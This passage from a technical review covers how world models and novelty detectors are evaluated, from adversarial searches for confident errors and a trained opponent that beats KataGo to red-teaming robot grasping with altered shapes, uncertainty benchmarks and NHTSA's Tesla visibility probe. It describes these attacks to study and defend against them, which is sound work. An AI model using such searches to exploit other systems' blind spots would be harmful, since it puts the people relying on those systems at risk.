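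A planner that penalises uncertainty, as MOPO does, may already search for confident errors by accident, because it favours plans whose value the model overestimates and on which the ensemble members agree. *How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?* (2026) proposes doing this deliberately as a test. Testers would search for the actions with the highest predicted value, execute a safe subset in reality or a trusted simulator, and report how far the results fall short of the predictions. They would also check whether rejecting uncertain plans reduces this shortfall.

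*Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) uses an objective similar to the constrained one in a board game. One of its attacks chooses legal moves that maximise the probability the model assigns to an illegal reply, so this probability measures both error and confidence. An alternative method picks the legal moves to which the model assigns the lowest probability. This leads to unfamiliar positions, but the model may handle them correctly.

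Researchers have attacked detectors of novel images for longer. *Better the Devil you Know* (2019) used an optimiser to alter novel images until the classifier was confident about them. Many then got past detectors that had worked well on the unaltered images, often with higher confidence than familiar images received. *On Attacking Out-Domain Uncertainty Estimation in Deep Neural Networks* (2022) made newer uncertainty estimators fail in the same way, using changes too small to see. Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein (2021), in *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free*, broke two published defences with better-adapted attacks and built a classifier whose detection of novel images comes with a guarantee against such manipulation.

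These attacks show that confident errors exist near almost any novel image, but a camera would almost never record the exact pixels they require, whereas the slippery floor can cause a confident error without such a coincidence. For a robot, $\mathcal X$ should therefore consist of physical settings rather than pixels, and the search should favor settings that are more likely to occur.

### Opponents trained to beat Go programs

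The board game Go offers the clearest evidence that search can expose confident errors in a very capable system. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time. They trained an opponent by having it repeatedly play a frozen copy of KataGo, using at most 14% of the computation used to train KataGo.

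The opponent won 97.3% of 1,000 games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, which is enough for play far above human level. When KataGo examined ten million positions per move, the opponent still won 72% of 50 games. It otherwise played poorly and lost to human amateurs. It won by steering KataGo into situations where KataGo misjudged the safety of a large group of stones. For most of a lost game, KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99%, and the estimate often fell sharply only one move before the decisive capture.

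Other programs had the same weakness. Without further training, the opponent beat two of them, Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo, in 6.1% and 3.5% of games. A human expert who studied the opponent's games won more than 90% of the time against a top-ranked KataGo bot. As far as Wang and colleagues knew, no professional or enthusiast had found the problem in years of use.

KataGo's developers began including positions from the attack in training, and the original opponent then almost stopped winning. But after further training, that opponent won 47% of games at 4,096 positions per move. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested this defence at greater strength, along with two others. One alternated nine rounds of attack and defence, and the other replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer, which processes the board differently.

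| Defence | New opponent | Positions examined per move | Opponent's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on known attack positions, 2023 version | Found a different weakness | 512 | 91% |
| The same, 2024 version | Variant of the old attack | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Last opponent in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| The same | Trained separately | 512 | 81% |
| The same | Trained separately | 4,096 | 4% |
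| Vision transformer | Variant of the old attack | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences made attacks more difficult, and the 4% result shows that a defended program can be hard to beat when it looks further ahead. But the separately trained opponent needed less than 5% of the computation that went into the program it beat at 512 positions. Most of the successful attacks differed from the first one only in ways that a human player would find minor.

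A second program, built on a transformer, had the same blind spot, so comparing the two programs' outputs, as an ensemble does, could easily miss it. Tseng and colleagues suspect that the cause is the programs' shared training method, in which a program plays only against itself.

More recent work has reduced the computation this kind of search requires. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, which looks for varied game situations that a policy handles badly and doesn't require a trained opponent.

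### Scenarios from generative models, tested on real robots

Go has exact rules, so an error in a simulated game is also an error in a real one, but a robot that fails in simulation may not fail on hardware. In *Geometric Red-Teaming for Robotic Manipulation*, Goel, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested whether such failures recur on real robots. A vision-language model chooses points on an object's surface that could plausibly move, such as the edges of a grip. An optimiser shifts those points, and a simulated robot tries to handle the new shape. The next round starts from the shapes the robot handled worst.

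The researchers then printed some of the shapes in plastic:

| Task on a real arm | Original shape | Altered shape |
|---|---|---|
| Inserting a plug, first altered shape | 90% success | 22.5% |
| Inserting a plug, second altered shape | 90% | 55% |
| Grasping a mustard bottle | 80% | 30% |
| Grasping a screwdriver | 90% | 35% |

In simulation, success with the two plugs was 25% and 45%, so the predictions were close. The language model helped only modestly. On 22 household objects, the full method cut success by 76%, while random changes at randomly chosen points cut it by 63%. For opening drawers, points chosen by people worked much better than points chosen by the model.

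*Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Gemini Robotics Team, 2025) replaces the physics simulator with a video model. An image editor adds objects to a photograph of the robot's table, and the video model predicts eight seconds of what the robot's cameras would see as it acts. Over 1,600 real trials showed that the system ranks policies and types of change well, although it underestimates success rates. It also predicted that one policy would touch a person's hand while grabbing a block and close a laptop on a pair of scissors. Both happened when the team rebuilt the scenes with real props.

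The team doesn't report how many predicted dangers did not recur, so the false-alarm rate is unknown. The video model also simulates contact between small objects poorly, and in one example an object appeared from nowhere. When the simulator is a learned model, $e(x)$ measures disagreement between two models rather than true error, so the search would miss a mistake that both share.

For vehicles, *SPHINX* (2026) uses a vision-language model to explain why a simulated car failed and a language model to rewrite the scenario so that the failure recurs or worsens. It ranks failures partly by how uncertain the driving model was, so it favours failures that a detector might well have caught.

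*Predictive Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) relies on a detector even more directly. The method edits photographs to show changes such as new lighting, then predicts the robot's success rate from the share of edited images that an anomaly detector flags. Across twelve changes and more than 500 real trials, the predictions were off by an average of 10 percentage points for one policy and 19 for another. The method correctly singled out a change in table height, which cut success from about 65% to 10%. But it can only find failures that the detector responds to, and Majumdar and colleagues acknowledge that it would miss changes that aren't visible, such as a change in an object's mass.

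None of these projects searched for errors that a detector failed to flag. The hardware trials show that failures found in simulation can also occur in reality, which is encouraging for such a search, but the Go studies remain the better evidence about confidence.

### What a simulator can and cannot express

A search covers only the settings the simulator can vary, so no optimiser will find the slippery floor if friction is fixed in the code. Simulated failures, however many, give no guarantee about worlds outside $\mathcal X$, for the same reasons that unseen distributions are unlearnable in general.

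However, a search in simulation can reveal a defect that also causes errors outside the simulator. For example, a search over friction could have led engineers to discover that Khan and Šiljak's predictors ignore the block's motion. The same defect would make the predictors miss a tilted table or a strong draught, neither of which is in the simulator.

Optimisers also exploit faults in simulators, which weakens this reply. Goel and colleagues caution that their simulator only approximates friction and contact, and that transfer to other tasks isn't guaranteed. Engineers would need to try to reproduce a sample of the failures on hardware and count how many don't recur.

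### Repairing a class or repairing examples

Engineers can train on an error that a search has found, but later success on the same case is weak evidence that they have fixed the cause. Goel and colleagues retrained their plug-inserting policy on each of two altered plug shapes, raising its real-world success rate from 22.5% to 90% on one and from 55% to 82.5% on the other. They report results only for those shapes and the original plug, so the policy may have learned only those shapes.

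Testing on related cases left out of the repair is more informative. Majumdar and colleagues retrained a policy with data from blue lighting, a blue table and a different table height. Success also rose two- to fivefold under other colours of lighting and table, so the retraining seems to have repaired a class of errors, though a narrow one. Performance in ordinary conditions improved as well, so some of the gain may have come from more training. Retraining a second policy on the same amount of ordinary data would show whether it did.

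Running a new search after retraining is a harder test, since it looks for the weaknesses that remain. *Probing and Enhancing the Robustness of GNN-based QEC Decoders with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) ran such a search on a network that corrects errors in quantum computers. Retraining cut successful attacks at the main weak point by 96%, from 36,610 to 1,339. A new search agent, trained from scratch, then found another weak point that accounted for most of its successful attacks.

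For the block-pushing robot, engineers could repair the detector using only changes in friction, withholding changes in table tilt and air resistance. They would then measure silent errors on the withheld changes, with the false-alarm rate held fixed. If 300 random trials on tilted tables produced no silent errors, their rate in such trials would probably be below 1%. A new search with the original budget and different starting points should also need far more trials to find a silent error than the first search did. If it finds one just as quickly on a slightly different floor, the engineers have fixed only the specific errors used in the repair.

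## What benchmarks and deployment records show

Published benchmarks work much like the test with withheld changes. Their designers combine familiar cases with one or more kinds of novel case, then measure how well a detector's scores separate the two. The result applies only to the kinds of change they chose, and a detector may do much better or worse on others.

### Which changes count as novel

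In an early large comparison of uncertainty methods, *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) rotated handwritten digits, distorted photographs in 16 ways at five levels of intensity, and replaced random entries in advertising data. Uncertainty estimates became less reliable with every method as these changes grew larger, and good calibration on familiar data usually didn't carry over. Ensembles did best on most tests, and five networks were enough for most of the benefit. A variational method did best on the digits, but the researchers struggled to make it work on larger problems, so testing only on digits would have led them to choose the wrong method for the other tasks.

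Rotation and blur are covariate shifts because they change the image but not its correct label. The advertising test is partly concept shift, because an entry that used to predict clicks now also appears at random. Ovadia and colleagues also tested images from classes absent from training, so none of the available labels was correct. Most methods trained on digits were confidently wrong about these images.

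Researchers disagree about which of these changes a detector should flag. *COOkeD* (2025), which presents a detector for image classifiers, follows the convention that only new classes count as novel, so an alarm on a blurred photograph of a familiar class is a false alarm. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Feature Construction in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) counts such an alarm as correct, because blur can also make a network unreliable.

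*Expecting The Unexpected* (Guille-Escuret, Noël and colleagues, 2023) measured how much the choice of detector matters. Its benchmark, BROAD, contains five kinds of change to ImageNet photographs. The table gives AUROCs for three detectors on a vision transformer. The third learns which combinations of several detectors' scores are normal on familiar images.

| Detector | New classes | Adversarial changes | Computer-generated images | Corrupted images | Several known objects in one image |
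|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 0.91 | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.79 | 0.72 |
| Mahalanobis distance, all layers | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.72 | 0.96 | 0.26 |
| Combination of scores | 0.95 | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.93 | 0.73 |

Softmax confidence and Mahalanobis distance appear about equally good at detecting unfamiliar inputs when tested only on new classes. Mahalanobis distance is much better than softmax confidence on corrupted images, but far worse than guessing on images with several objects. Guille-Escuret and colleagues conclude that detectors are reliable only for the kinds of unfamiliar input their designers anticipated.

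Combining scores helped on BROAD, but every change in that benchmark alters the image at least slightly, so it doesn't test cases like the slippery floor, where the image stays the same but the right answer changes.

### Changed physics in a lunar lander

OOD-RL-Bench, the test suite from Mittag and colleagues, does include changes in the rule. Its demonstration uses LunarLander, a simple game in which an agent fires engines to land a spacecraft. The researchers fitted eight detectors to 30 ordinary episodes. They then tested nine changes in 20 new episodes each, introducing the change a third of the way through each episode. The first five changes in the table alter the recorded observations, and the last four alter what the agent's actions do.

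| Change | Best detector | AUROC | Average delay before its alarm, in steps (maximum 334) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor noise | Rolling statistics | 0.999 | 0.1 |
| Sensor dropout | Rolling statistics | 0.998 | 0.9 |
| Some readings shuffled in time | Rolling statistics | 0.999 | 0 |
| Sudden jump in all readings | Density | 0.997 | 0 |
| Delayed readings | Prediction residual | 0.697 | 323 |
| Stuck engine control | Density | 0.919 | 45 |
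| Larger movement at every step | Prediction residual | 0.927 | 297 |
| Larger movement only when the main engine fires | Prediction residual | 0.636 | 334 |
| Movement that grows gradually | Prediction residual | 0.869 | 326 |

The rolling-statistics detector summarises recent steps using quantities such as averages and slopes. Both this and the density detector caught four of the five observation changes almost at once. The exception was delay, where each reading is normal but arrives late. The density detector did best on the stuck control because the fault soon pushed the lander into unusual states, which the detector picked up rather than the fault itself.

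The prediction residual ranked the steps best for the other three changes in the physics. Ensemble disagreement was not the best on any of the nine changes, and its average AUROC was 0.72, compared with 0.87 for the residual. The slippery-floor experiment had a similar result.

But the residual's alarm was very late because Mittag and colleagues had set its threshold at the highest score on held-out ordinary data, and most scores rose after the change but stayed below that threshold. When movement changed only with the main engine, the alarm never sounded. For the larger movement at every step, rolling statistics ranked almost as well (0.899) and sounded the alarm after 27 steps on average.

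The size of a change matters as much as its kind. The AUROC of 0.927 was for movements 2.2 times their normal size, and it dropped to 0.61 for movements 1.15 times their normal size.

A detector can also score well on a benchmark for the wrong reason. One detector, which measures how quickly similar trajectories diverge, had an average AUROC of 0.90 when Mittag and colleagues compared its scores before and after each change. But its scores also rose late in ordinary episodes, where nothing had changed. When they compared each score with one from the same step of an ordinary episode, the AUROC fell to 0.54. The AUROCs in the table use this stricter comparison. The results come from one game and one trained agent, so the detectors' ranking could well differ for a robot with a camera.

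### Ranking errors and sizing them

A late alarm from a well-ranked score is one example of a wider problem. Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis (2026), in *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift*, tested 12 methods on seven engineering datasets. Each method had to give a range that contains the true value 95% of the time. The researchers tested it under three conditions:

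- **No shift.** Training and test cases come from the same random split.
- **Soft shift.** Test cases lean towards one end of a variable such as temperature, but still overlap with the training data.
- **Hard shift.** In five datasets, the test cases lie wholly outside the training range, such as concrete older than any in the training data. In the other two, the inputs largely overlap but the rule changes.

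For four of the methods, the table shows the share of true values that fell inside the range and the range's average width under hard shift as a share of all the values in the dataset.

| Method | No shift | Soft shift | Hard shift | Width under hard shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted decision trees (NGBoost) | 88% | 81% | 40% | 15% |
| Ensemble of five networks | 96% | 91% | 60% | 41% |
| Gaussian process with conformal calibration | 96% | 94% | 75% | 67% |
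| Weighted conformal prediction, answered cases only | 96% | 95% | 88% | 36% |

The ensemble's ranges were far too narrow under hard shift, but they still tended to be wider where its errors were larger. Across datasets, the median rank correlation between range width and error size was 0.65.

Suppose four pushes miss their predicted end points by 1, 2, 4 and 8 centimetres, and the ensemble gives margins of 0.4, 0.8, 1.6 and 3.2 centimetres. Every block lands outside its margin, although the margins rank the errors correctly. A planner can use these margins to choose the safest of the four pushes. But if it accepts the last push because the edge of the table is 5 centimetres beyond the predicted end point, the block may fall off. A fixed margin of 10 centimetres would contain every error but wouldn't help the planner choose.

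Multiplying the ensemble's margins by three would solve the problem in this example, but engineers can learn that factor only from outcomes in the new conditions. Lawal and colleagues did not test whether a correction fitted to the old data would carry over, though their tuning results are discouraging. Settings that improved the ranges on held-out training data also tended to improve them under soft shift, but under hard shift the correlation between the two improvements was only 0.04.

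Weighted conformal prediction avoids many bad ranges by declining to answer. It weights past errors by how much more common their inputs are in the new conditions, as Mittal and Gupta did for their robot arm. The new case also gets a weight, and its error counts as unknown and possibly infinite. If $w_i$ are the weights of the past cases and $w_*$ is the weight of the new one, the method can give a finite 95% range only if

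$$\frac{w_*}{w_*+\sum_i w_i}\le 0.05.$$

If 100 past cases each have weight 1, the method answers a new case of weight 2, which makes up about 2% of the total weight, but abstains on one of weight 10, which makes up 9%. Under hard shift it abstained on 85% of cases on average, and on 98% in the five datasets outside the training range. When it answered, its ranges contained 93% to 97% of true values on three datasets and 67% on a fourth, where it answered only about eight cases per run.

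This is a sensible response to unfamiliar inputs, but an abstention doesn't prove that anything has changed. On a small dataset about yachts, the method abstained on 31% of cases even without a shift, because it had too few past errors to work with. It also needs a batch of inputs from the new conditions to estimate the weights. Since the weights depend only on inputs, they can't be used to detect a change in the rule. In the two datasets where the rule changed, the method still answered 63% and 32% of cases. Its ranges were accurate there (97% and 95%), but no theorem guaranteed this.

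The changed rules were less damaging than the unfamiliar inputs. Averaged over the 11 methods that always answer, coverage was 81% under the changed rules and 46% on the unfamiliar inputs. Neither changed rule was as drastic as a floor on which blocks no longer stop.

### An air-quality sensor in its first winter

One of those two datasets comes from a low-cost sensor and a certified analyser that stood side by side on a city road in Italy from March 2004 to April 2005. Lawal and colleagues used the data from before December to train models that estimate carbon monoxide from the sensor's readings, then tested them on the winter data.

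On held-out hours before December, the ranges contained 93% to 97% of the analyser's values. From December to March, the ensemble's 95% ranges contained only 77% to 84% each month. Cold weather and ageing had changed how the sensor responded to the gas. For any single input, at most 1.6% of the winter readings fell outside the earlier limits, so checking each input against those limits would rarely have raised an alarm. But the winter inputs differed as a group, and weighted conformal prediction abstained on 68% of them.

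The analyser recorded a reference value for every hour in the test, including hours when nothing seemed wrong, so the researchers could calculate how often the models erred. They trained the models years later, so nobody relied on them at the time.

### Crashes in glare and dust

Investigators of road crashes rarely have such a reference. *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) reports the first stage of an investigation by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator. The investigation covers Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), a driver-assistance system that uses only cameras to monitor the road. Tesla had added a detector meant to warn the driver when the cameras' view is poor.

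The agency identified nine crashes, one of them fatal. In those it reviewed, the system did not detect common conditions that impaired its view, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. In crashes the agency learned of from Tesla's responses, FSD had also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. Tesla estimated that a later update to the detector might have affected three of the nine. The agency says the data "raise concerns", which is not a finding that the system is defective.

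These crashes are direct evidence about the driver alert, but only indirect evidence about the system's confidence. If no alert came in time, the detector's score may have stayed low, it may have risen without passing the threshold, or the system may have recognised the problem but warned the driver too late. In *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter of 2 July, NHTSA asked Tesla for information that could distinguish between these explanations. It asked how the system recognises an obscured view, for instance through confidence scores, and how long recognition and warning each take. It also asked for the alerts before each crash, including those not shown to drivers, and which conditions the system can't recognise.

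Tesla had built a detector for poor visibility, so it had anticipated glare, fog and dust. The case therefore shows that anticipating a problem isn't enough, but it doesn't directly test how a detector handles an unforeseen one.

### Errors that leave no record

NHTSA (2026) estimates that the second stage of the investigation covers about 3.2 million vehicles. Dividing nine crashes by that number would not give the detector's miss rate. The agency says limits in Tesla's data and labelling may have led to under-reporting. Even a complete list of crashes would leave out every miss in which the driver noticed the danger or the road was clear, as well as the times the alarm worked and prevented a crash.

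Suppose two detectors are each used on 10,000 drives through fog. The first misses the fog 1,000 times and the second 20 times, but with each detector, drivers avoid a crash after all but nine of the misses. Crash reports would include nine misses for each detector, even though the first misses fog fifty times as often. The agency has asked Tesla for monthly mileage, which would help it estimate how often reported crashes happen, but not how often the detector fails.

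Benchmarks have a different selection problem. Researchers know how many novel cases they created, so they can calculate a detection rate, but they also chose the cases and their severity. Oh and colleagues also argue that, partly because of publication bias, researchers don't acknowledge how common failures like that of their infrared tumour classifier are. The classifier's accuracy seemed acceptable until they compared it with that of a classifier trained on stained tissue.

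To estimate how often a deployed detector misses errors, engineers need to check a random sample of the cases it did not flag. They also need a reference measurement that doesn't fail under the same conditions as the detector. The certified analyser provided one on the Italian road, and a sensor that works in fog could provide one for a random sample of drives.
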